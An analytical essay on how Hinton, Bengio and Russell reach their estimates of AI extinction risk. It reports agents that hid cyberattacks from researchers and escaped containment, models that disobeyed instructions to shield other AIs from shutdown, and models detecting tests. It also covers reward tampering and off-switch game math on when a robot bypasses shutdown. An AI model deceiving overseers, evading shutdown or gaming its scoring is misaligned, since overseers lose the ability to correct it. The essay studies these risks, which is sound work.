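Hinton gave a more careful version of the argument to The Atlantic in September 2026, summarized in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. In his example, people ask an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that getting rid of people is the best way. A really smart one would understand that the request was meant to make the world better for people, and wouldn't do it. This rules out the cruder argument that a superintelligence would be too literal-minded to see what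 anyone wants. Hinton still worries that a system can understand what people want and yet care mainly about the goal. It might then often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

The main objection, which Hinton attributes to LeCun, his friend and former postdoctoral researcher, is that people build these systems and so will build them to be obedient. On this view, evolution gave babies and animals a drive to survive and dominate, but a machine has no such drive unless somebody puts it there. The subgoal argument partly answers this, because the drive could arise from planning without anyone putting it there. But that holds only for a system that pursues its goal with few limits on time, means or scope, since a system that gives up when a person objects has little use for control.

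So the dispute is partly about engineering, and Hinton agrees that it is unresolved. He told Bartlett that the task might be hopeless or possible. He also pointed The Atlantic to an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had instructions to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and they went on to cooperate with one another and hide their actions from the researchers. This is evidence that AI systems can use deception as a means without being told to. It is weaker evidence about control, because the agents' instructions were already to break into something.

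Hinton added an evolutionary argument in the Lazarus interview. If several advanced AIs exist and one is better at making copies of itself, it will come to outnumber the others, and being kind to humans may not help it spread. This depends on AIs copying themselves freely. As long as companies decide which models to run, selection favors models that customers will pay for.

Unlike the weight-sharing argument, the argument about subgoals was not new when Hinton made it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had set it out in 2014, and people in the rationalist community had been discussing it for longer. Hinton's acceptance still adds some support, since he had long been unpersuaded, but it is closer to another endorsement of the same argument than to a new one.

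### The estimates, with their outcomes and dates

In May 2023 Hinton didn't want to give Lazarus a number. When pressed, he gave what he called a sloppy summary of Blaise Pascal, saying that with two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on, "you should say 50 per cent". This rule for people who know nothing has a well-known flaw because its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who knows just as little but treats extinction, permanent loss of control, an uneasy truce and a good outcome as equally likely would put extinction at 25 percent.

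He soon settled on lower figures, which journalists often quote as if they all measured one thing.

| When and where | Figure | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, his usual figure | About 10% | AI destroys humanity | 30 years |
| June 2024, METR session | Above 50% privately; 10–20% allowing for others' views | The "existential threat" | None given |
| December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | 10–20% | AI destroys humanity | 30 years |
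| 2025, CBS | 10–20% | AI takes over | None given |
| June 2025, *The Diary of a CEO* | 10–20% | AI wipes people out | None given |
| September 2026, BBC Newsnight | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills everyone | 10 years |
| October 2026, The Guardian | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | "Coming decades" |

Six months before the Radio 4 interview, Hinton had already given the same range at the session with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more* (2024) nevertheless reported the interview as a new increase from his estimate of 10 percent, and ZME Science called his Radio 4 answer "chilling".

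The outcome Hinton's estimate refers to has also shifted. On CBS in 2025, according to Fortune, he gave 10 to 20 percent as the chance that AI would take over, which need not mean that everyone dies. Ma's 2025 article gives the same figure as the chance of extinction after somebody develops superintelligence. If superintelligence has only an even chance of being developed, a 15 percent risk of extinction afterward is a 7.5 percent risk overall.

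On Newsnight the day after Coxon's resignation, the presenter asked Hinton about the warning from inside Anthropic that AI had more than a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. According to ifeng's Chinese-language report *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he replied that 10 percent seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that nobody really knew how to make one, and that 1 percent would be silly. He said he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer.

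The Newsnight answer is more alarming than the earlier ones because it covers a shorter period, although the number is no higher. If the risk is spread evenly, 15 percent over thirty years is about half a percent a year, and 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year. Hinton was also reacting to Hubinger's figure of 10 percent, so listing the two as separate estimates partly double-counts Hubinger's.

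### The private figure above 50 percent

At the METR session, Hinton said, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%". He explained that he doesn't usually say so because other people think the risk is lower, and that a plausible figure that accounts for the views of everyone he knows would be 10 to 20 percent.

Forecasters distinguish between a person's independent impression, which is what they would conclude from their own reasoning, and their all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what other informed people think. People should normally base decisions on their all-things-considered view. But a reader who wants to combine the opinions of several experts needs their independent impressions, because each expert's all-things-considered view already takes other experts' opinions into account.

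Suppose, with invented numbers, that three researchers privately put the risk at 60, 10 and 5 percent, an average of 25. If only the most worried one defers, by moving halfway toward the average of the other two, the published figures are about 34, 10 and 5, and their average is about 16. If all three defer in the same way, the published figures are about 34, 21 and 20. Their average is still 25, but the gap between the highest and lowest falls from 55 points to about 14, which hides most of the disagreement.

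Deference lowered Hinton's public figure by a factor of at least two and a half, contrary to the groupthink charge. His 10 to 20 percent is therefore a poor measure of what he concluded from his own arguments. On this evidence, a critic who wants to correct it for social influence would have to raise it.

Hinton's downward adjustment only partly answers the charge of groupthink, because a man who adjusts his estimate to the people he knows would have raised it if he had known different people. His private estimate may also have been influenced by others, and he made the remark in 2024 to an audience that works on AI risk. When Bartlett asked him a year later whom he would bet on, Hinton said that LeCun, who puts the risk very low, and Yudkowsky, who is confident of extinction, were both extreme, and that the truth lay somewhere between them, though he didn't know where. His estimate of 10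 to 20 percent was "just gut" and rested on the hope that the ingenious people still building these systems will find a way to make them safe. Here too, he based his estimate partly on other people's positions.

### Huang's objection and Hinton's answer

On Ezra Klein's podcast on September 23, 2026, Jensen Huang said, "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). He added that a figure isn't scientific just because it comes from a scientist, and that such predictions do harm, for example by scaring young people away from college. He also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong.

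Hinton and Huang hardly disagree on the first point. Scribner notes that Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a probability. Neither Hinton's 10 to 20 percent nor Huang's "0% chance" for 2030 came from an experiment or model. If nobody knows how to make the estimate, Hinton has just as little basis for calling 1 percent silly.

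The claim about Hinton's record is exaggerated. He made a notable mistake in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Hospitals still need radiologists. But he was right about neural networks when most of his field was wrong, which gives him a better record on the central technical question than almost anyone else. He has mostly had to shorten his forecasts of AI progress after expecting it to be slower than it was, though none of this shows whether his judgment about extinction is sound.

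Hinton answered in The Guardian on October 13. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton said he wasn't predicting anything specific but was pointing to a serious risk. He said that if someone told you a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus".

The comparison makes Hinton's estimate seem somewhat better founded than it is, since a figure for bus crashes would come from counting crashes. It also leaves out the benefits of AI, although Hinton himself expects it to be magnificent for medicine and education. But it shows why the exact number matters less than Huang supposes. Hardly anyone would board a bus with a 5 percent chance of crashing, or even 1 percent, so Hinton's advice would hold even if his estimate were ten times too high. It would not hold if the risk were below 0.01 percent, as LeCun has estimated, because a person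 with a good reason to travel might well accept that risk.

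## Yoshua Bengio's change of mind and break with the labs

Yoshua Bengio began his research career in 1986 and has spent most of it at the Université de Montréal, where he founded Mila, an AI research institute. He stayed at the university when Hinton joined Google and LeCun joined Facebook in 2013, so he had no job at an AI company to resign from. He helped develop attention, a technique that lets a neural network pick out the parts of its input that matter most. Other researchers built on it to create the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). The people he broke with at the frontier labs include former students and others who use his work.

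In 2016 Bengio co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI tools for businesses. The American software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020, and he stayed on as an adviser. Element AI gave him little reason to exaggerate the danger of AI, because it didn't compete with the frontier labs and was sold more than two years before he began warning about extinction. His current interest in LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025 to design safer AI, is more relevant, because donors and governments have more reason to fund its work if they think the danger is real.

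### What ChatGPT changed

Bengio knew the argument that AI could cause human extinction long before he accepted it. He had read some of the AI safety literature, his student David Krueger was very worried, and in 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book on the subject. That year The New York Times quoted him as calling such fears "ridiculous". Robert Wiblin reminded him of this in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. In the published highlights, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Bengio replies that he probably meant the *Terminator* scenario, with its robots and time travel, but that he was also "hiding behind the belief" that the danger lay far in the future.

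*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay Bengio posted in August 2023, describes how he abandoned that belief. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more. Then GPT-4 showed progress in deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. Several researchers, including Bengio in his own papers, had argued that neural networks lacked some ingredient for this, yet he thought OpenAI had probably changed little apart from using more computing power and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He had once expected human-level AI in "decades to centuries", but now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

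His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted in June 2023, had given the same range with 95 percent confidence, so the percentages are evidently rough. But his change of mind is good evidence against the groupthink charge. He had heard the warnings for years without acting on them, and he changed his view when a machine did something his own research had led him not to expect.

This surprise was only about timing. To explain why AI would surpass people, Bengio pointed to a talk by Hinton about how quickly computers can share what they learn. He noted that people speaking to one another convey only about 39 bits per second. Because Bengio drew on Hinton's argument, their agreement that AI will surpass people is not fully independent evidence.

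### Motivated reasoning in the other direction

On October 8, 2026, Bengio published an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, in which he admitted that for a long time he had played down colleagues' warnings. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning," he wrote, because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He had already written of "looking the other way" in the 2023 essay, and had told Wiblin that the reason was wanting to feel good about his work, "not money."

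Bengio describes a pressure on researchers to dismiss AI's dangers, whereas the industry-interest charge assumes that people whose careers depend on AI are inclined to exaggerate them. If many researchers feel the pressure he describes, a warning from one of them is closer to a statement against interest, and the silence of the others is less reassuring. In the invented example of employees who would lose their shares by speaking out, the probability of a warning was 0.10 if the risk was serious and 0.01 if it wasn't. If researchers feel an equally strong pressure, their silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which makes it very weak evidence of safety.

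Bengio's account is his own recollection of his motives, and he was a professor with no AI model to sell. A chief executive raising money may feel the same reluctance to think ill of the work but also see an advantage in sounding alarmed. Bengio mostly lost comfort by giving his warning. He told Time, in its 2023 profile *Yoshua Bengio*, that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

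Wiblin objected that this sort of explanation works equally well in reverse, since skeptics say that people who work on AI safety want to believe their work is important. The objection can also be made against Bengio, because he says love for his children changed his mind. He told Wiblin that reason alone is too weak to overcome a comfortable belief. Fear for one's family is no better a basis for estimating a probability than pride in one's research. In 2023 Bengio accepted that biases were probably still affecting his thinking.

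His best defense is that he looked for someone to prove him wrong. He opened the FAQ by writing, "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry," and told Wiblin that he had sought out people who thought everything would be fine. Outsiders can't check how hard he tried, but the FAQ answers the skeptics' objections one at a time, so readers can at least judge whether he understood them.

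### How an AI could acquire goals of its own

Bengio published his first full version of the argument in May 2023 as *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. By a rogue AI he means an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He reasons as follows:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible.
2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool the copies' experience and read the whole internet.
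3. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that pursues them.
4. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming people.
5. Nobody yet knows how to provide that guarantee.

Bengio acknowledges that this shows only that someone could build a rogue AI. He then suggests that a person who wanted to kill a great many people might build one deliberately, or that companies and armies might build one by accident while competing to make their systems more autonomous.

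This argument leaves out the possibility that by then everyone else will have powerful AI to defend themselves with. In the FAQ, Bengio agrees that good AIs could help, but says the defenders would first have to know how to make theirs safe. He worries most about a new algorithm that suddenly puts one system far ahead of all the others. He grants that society has a chance to adapt if progress is slow enough. The argument is therefore much weaker for someone who expects AI to improve steadily and several developers to keep pace with one another.

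Two years later, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explained in more detail how the accident could happen. Companies train a language model in two main stages, and Bengio thinks both can give it goals that nobody intended. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate human writing, and it may pick up the tendency to try to stay alive that this writing reflects. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to produce whatever earns a high score. Staying in operation and gaining power help with almost any goal, including earning a high score, as in Hinton's argument about subgoals.

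The extreme case is reward tampering, in which a system seizes control of the process that scores it and gives itself the highest score. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking back control. Bengio and colleagues cite a mathematical result that reward tampering is the best way to maximize reward, if the system can do it. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio compared it to a company that is supposed to maximize profit within the law and lobbies to change the law.

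Such goals are harder to override in more capable systems. Ambiguous instructions do little harm if a system can think of only a few plans, but a more capable system can search until it finds a plan that satisfies the wording and defeats the purpose. Advanced models can also often detect when researchers are testing them, so good behavior in a test may not show that a correction worked. In 80,000 Hours' transcript of the April 2026 interview, Bengio calls the companies' repeated fixes a game of cat and mouse in which the mouse is growing.

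He also mentions experiments in which AI models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He suspects the models learned this by imitating people, because it is hard to see how protecting another AI would earn a reward. But a model that has earned rewards for being helpful might help other AIs too, so the experiments don't settle where the behavior comes from. Bengio says nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the companies' current methods will fail.

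### An AI that only predicts

Bengio's proposed solution is Scientist AI, a system that estimates what is true and has no goals. Its developers could train it on much the same text that companies use now, but they would label most sentences as "somebody wrote this" and a much smaller number, such as proven theorems and scientific measurements, as facts. The system would learn to explain why people wrote what they did, using hypotheses about the world and assigning probabilities to them. If thousands of people wrote that the Earth is flat, the best explanation would be that they share a false belief.

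The first use would be as a guardrail. Before an ordinary AI agent took an action, the predictor would estimate

P(harm | action, context)

which is the probability of harm if the agent takes that action in those circumstances. If the estimate were above a limit that people had set, the guardrail would block the action. Like a weather model, the predictor would have no stake in the result, so it should have no reason to let a dangerous action through.

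One objection is that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Anyone could ask it how likely each action is to achieve some goal, and then take the action with the highest score. Bengio now plans to build agents in roughly this way, while also asking the predictor whether each action is safe. But an agent that searches through enough actions will tend to find some that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, just as people find wordings that trick chatbots into breaking their rules. Bengio replies that the predictor would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and would reject questions it couldn't answer reliably. He adds that the same model would serve as both agent and guardrail, so the agent couldn't become more capable than the guardrail.

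These answers reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the same fallible network produces the estimate of trust. Bengio's mathematical guarantees depend on how well the training works, and he accepts that real networks will always make mistakes. He expects more computing power to bring the system closer to the ideal. When he spoke to Wiblin, he had not yet published the mathematics, so other researchers couldn't check it.

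Other critics doubt that the system could compete. Wiblin asked why companies weren't investing in it if, as Bengio thinks, it might be more capable than their own models. Bengio replied that the companies don't really understand the idea yet and are too busy trying to survive from month to month. Linch, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared an army whose AI answers questions about where to aim with an army whose AI simply shoots. Linch argued that the second army would have the advantage and that the same might be true of businesses.

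Timing may be a bigger problem. By the spring of 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors, but training a model to match the best would cost billions. Bengio says the work won't take a decade, because he can reuse most of the existing tools. He thinks it would be irrational not to try, though he doesn't promise that it will be ready in time. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thinks that even an honest predictor wouldn't save anyone by default, since many developers would never ask it whether their plans were safe and others would go ahead after hearing that they weren't. He would want a global ban on superintelligence first. Bengio agrees that a technical solution isn't enough without international agreements.

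### Twenty percent and one percent

In July 2023 Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." He based this figure on several estimates, including a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50 percent chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn on humanity at scale. ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) defined "doom" to include both AI that acts on its own and AI that people deploy against humanity. In the FAQ, Bengio also counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic. His 20 percent therefore covers more outcomes than Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for AI wiping people out, so the two figures don't show that Bengio is more worried.

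The FAQ contains a formula for working out such an estimate:

risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

A is the event that within ten years people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is the event that someone deliberately tells it to do something catastrophic, and C is the event that someone makes it autonomous and dangerous by mistake. D is the event that existing defenses hold. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. If B and C each had a 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 51 percent.

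If Bengio used this formula for the ABC estimate, his inputs imply that he gave existing defenses a 20 to 60 percent chance of holding. The formula also assumes that governments introduce no relevant regulation, and it excludes superhuman AI that arrives after the first ten years. The 20 percent estimate is therefore closer to a warning about the consequences of inaction than to a forecast.

Since then Bengio has relied more on an argument that doesn't depend on such an estimate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports his view that extinction, or the destruction of democracy, would be so terrible that even a 1 percent chance of it is "not acceptable". With about eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 80 million. Someone who thinks 20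 percent is absurd could put the risk at 1 percent and still agree with Bengio about what to do.

In the 2023 essay he illustrates the point with the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. In 1939 Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction had perhaps a 10 percent chance of working and considered it conservative to play down that possibility, while Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would work and take precautions. A scientist can reasonably avoid claiming something the evidence doesn't show, but someone deciding what to build has to allow for the possibility that it's true.

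Like Hinton's comparison with the bus, the 1 percent argument needs a lower limit, below which a risk is acceptable. In the October letter, Bengio wrote that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, that standard would rule out nearly every powerful technology and give no weight to the people better medicine could save. The 1 percent argument also doesn't include Bengio's own estimate of the risk, so adding "1 percent is unacceptable" to a list of high estimates misreads it.

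Bengio's outlook has improved. In January, Sharon Goldman reported in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate". Now he was very confident that developers could build AI without hidden goals. He admitted that this opinion was uncommon among people who focus on catastrophic risks, so conformity to that group does not easily explain it. But he was describing his own project, which gives him a motive to be optimistic. He was more cautious soon afterward in an interview for Transformer's *The ball is in policymakers' hands* (2026), where he answered "I really don't know" when asked whether researchers would solve the problem in time.

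By April he thought a small group using AI to seize lasting power was probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control. He gave no new figure for either, so the 20 percent from 2023 may not be his current estimate.

### The Security Council and the call to leave

In September 2026 Bengio addressed the United Nations Security Council about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to hide what they had done. According to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), he said he understood why many people suspected the companies of "a marketing stunt", but that many independent experts had validated the reports. This is a good answer to suspicions about the incidents, but no expert can check warnings of extinction in the same way.

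Altman and Amodei also spoke, and Bengio wrote in his October letter that their speeches were "very similar to mine". He quoted Altman: "We have a choice in front of us." Amodei had told CBS that month, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Bengio and the companies now describe the danger in almost the same words, so readers can't tell from the words alone who is sincere.

Bengio and the companies still disagree about whether the companies are free to stop. By Bengio's account, each American company says it must get ahead because only it will use the technology morally, and all of them say the United States must get there before China. He rejects both arguments because, he says, no company and neither country is prepared to build such AI safely. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council. The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and he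 answered that they can. A company that stopped alone might lose its place to a less careful rival, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good. Bengio replies that if every company reasons this way, the race will end badly for all of them.

Bengio also asked for rules that would cost the companies money. Developers would have to obtain a license, carry liability insurance, and satisfy independent experts that a system was safe both before training it and before releasing it. These proposals make it hard to see him as a spokesman for the industry, but they could still help the large labs. People who suspect regulatory capture would point out that a giant company can afford licenses and insurance more easily than a new one can.

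Bengio has also been accused of distracting from AI's present harms. In Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the journalist Alex Reisner complains that Bengio talked about future deception by AI without mentioning the fake videos already affecting public debate, or chatbots' effects on mental health. This may be a fair criticism of that talk, but it doesn't fit his career. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, when he still thought extinction was a remote concern, and he named the concentration of power as one of three global threats in his speech to the Council.

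Bengio went further in the October letter than in the speech, asking employees who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He granted that they have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He quoted Coxon, who had resigned the month before, on colleagues who had come to accept the race as inevitable. Alexander is no less worried than Bengio about the outcome, but he thinks careful people can do more good inside the leading companies.

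Bengio has a stake in whether researchers quit the labs, because he needed to hire the same people he was urging to leave. In the same letter, he announced that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, and wrote that it and similar groups lacked time "and people like you".

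## Stuart Russell's academic case

Hinton and Bengio took the danger of extinction seriously only after they saw what recent language models could do, but Stuart Russell was warning about it eight years before ChatGPT. In the spring of 2014, he, Stephen Hawking, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in a newspaper article that creating AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned how to avoid the risks.

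Russell grew up in Britain, studied physics at Oxford and earned a doctorate at Stanford before becoming a professor at Berkeley. With Peter Norvig, he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. According to TIME's *Stuart Russell*, he spent the first half of his career speeding up the development of the technology he now warns about.

After the 2014 article, Russell published a mathematical study of off switches with three colleagues in 2016 and his book *Human Compatible* in 2019. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Two months later he and Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He testified against OpenAI in May 2026. In June he warned that humanity was losing control of AI, according to *KI-Experte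 Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026), and he gave more warnings that autumn.

Russell began warning about AI before OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so he can't have started in order to help it. The dates are weaker evidence against the groupthink charge, because Russell knew the rationalists' arguments early. The 2010 edition of his textbook cited Yudkowsky, and the 2014 article named MIRI as one of the few institutes working on the problem. The groupthink charge therefore depends on whether he has reasons of his own.

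### Machines that pursue the wrong objective

In *Human Compatible*, Russell blames the danger on how his field defines its goal. AI researchers have mostly tried to build machines that achieve whatever objective people give them, and his own textbook taught generations of students to think this way. But people are bad at writing down everything they care about. King Midas, for example, asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

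A person who makes this kind of mistake with a weak machine can switch it off and try again. But a capable machine with a fixed objective would try to prevent the shutdown, for the reason Hinton and Bengio give in their arguments about subgoals. As Russell put it in a 2016 article in Scientific American, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine would also resist having its objective changed, since it would then stop pursuing the old one.

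Russell didn't invent this argument. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and others, credits a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. It also quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". The worry is therefore much older than the rationalist community, though that community did more than anyone else to develop it.

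Russell's remedy is more distinctive. He proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would treat someone trying to switch it off as evidence that it had misunderstood those preferences.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell tested this idea in a simple game with two players, a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action, such as booking her an expensive trip. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or press the off switch.

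Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. A rational human who knows what she wants will allow the action if it is worth +10 and press the switch if it is worth −20. The robot's three choices then have these average values:

- acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

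So the robot does best to leave the switch alone and wait. Its incentive to defer is 6, the difference between waiting and the better of the other two choices. With a rational human, the incentive is always

min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

where U is the action's value to her and E means the average. In this example, the first term is 10 × 0.6 = 6, the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off. The second is 20 × 0.4 = 8, the harm it would risk by acting without asking. Neither term can be negative, so a robot dealing with a rational human never loses by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off on average.

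The result depends on her decision carrying information. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, so the robot would do better to switch itself off and would have no reason to respect her use of the switch.

The incentive to defer also depends on the robot being unsure of the action's value. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it has no incentive to defer. If there is also any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake, waiting is worse than acting, and the robot's best choice is to bypass her. This robot is the fixed-objective machine of *Human Compatible*, and the game shows why Russell thinks its certainty makes it dangerous.

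### Human error and mistaken beliefs

Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Their mathematical model has people err mostly when little is at stake, but the arithmetic is easier if the human errs equally often whether the action is good or bad. If she errs 10 percent of the time in the original example, waiting is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 8, or 4.6, which is still the robot's best choice. For a more confident robot, waiting is the best choice only if the human errs far less often.

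| Robot's probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a rational human | Incentive to defer | Human error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Bypassing people is fine if the robot's confidence is justified, as with the toddler. But suppose programmers accidentally build a robot that gives the action a 0.99 chance of being good when the true chance is 0.6, and the human errs 5 percent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for the human about 9.4, so it acts. It therefore bypasses the off switch when the human needs it, because acting is actually worth −2 and waiting 5.3.

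Ryan Carey, then a researcher at MIRI, made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a kind of game in which a machine learns what a person wants while helping her. Carey showed that if programmers make mistakes in what they tell the machine about human values, it can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He wanted safeguards that would work even if most of the system was wrong, for example by relying on one small part that engineers had verified.

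Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct and an underconfident one would be useless, so designers must represent the machine's uncertainty accurately. That is a fair description of the task, but it doesn't help designers check whether they have succeeded. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop connected with MIRI, extended the model to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality. It found the original assumptions about both "typically not realistic" and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

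A robot with other ways to learn what people want poses a further problem. It might disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere and then decide for itself, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. He argued that a machine that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them. This does no harm if what it has learned is right, but nobody can correct the machine if its method of learning was flawed.

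The original game also assumes that the human knows how good the action is. Suppose instead that the robot has private evidence and is 99% sure the action is good, while she is only 60% sure. On her information the action is worth −2, so if she is rational she will press the switch. The robot expects 9.7 from acting and 0 from waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which Russell co-wrote, studies such cases and finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid being switched off. This is a serious limitation, because a superintelligent system would know a great deal that people don't. Russell is also a more credible witness for having helped to publish it.

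The history of the game is fairly good evidence that Russell isn't just repeating MIRI's views. In 2015 Yudkowsky and three co-authors tried to design a machine that would accept being switched off, but their best design was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Russell's group found a different answer to the same problem and proved theorems about it, and a MIRI researcher then criticized the result in print. In Goldman's terms, Russell looks like someone who would have noticed an error in at least this part of the argument. But both sides assumed that self-preservation was a problem worth solving, so their disagreement about how to solve it adds less support for the claim that the problem is real. The work also had outside ties, since Open Philanthropy helped fund the 2016 study and Abbeel also held a post at OpenAI.

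Even if the theory were flawless, companies might not want to use it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants lowers its value to the customer, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from. They concluded that systems that let people turn them off are likely to be less valuable. The theory also assumes that designers can specify what a machine believes about human preferences. Nobody can do this directly for a language model, whose beliefs, if it has any, are spread across billions of weights.

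### A limit instead of an estimate

Russell often appears in lists of scientists who think AI could cause extinction, but he doesn't seem to have given a probability of his own. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives figures from Hinton, Bengio and several others. It has only a statement from Russell that the competition to build human-level AI is "a race towards the edge of a cliff".

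Lawyers asked Russell about estimates of AI risk in a deposition on December 2, 2025, for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his answers. Asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk, Russell said it was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work". He couldn't say where the widely quoted estimates came from, and he took the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25 percent to be a best guess.

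OpenAI's lawyer nevertheless told a hearing in March 2026 that Russell had determined there was a risk of 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, according to Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell was only citing industry leaders' estimates to support his view that a risk exists. Their explanation is plausible, because a risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over ten years, and 3 percent a year to about 26 percent. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Amodei have given similar figures, of 10 percent and 25 percent respectively. The lawyer's range probably came from converting other people's guesses into yearly rates.

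Russell does offer a limit on how much risk people should accept. In the deposition, he put it at about 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the natural risk from asteroids. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), an interview from the same month, he reasoned that if society accepts a one in ten million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

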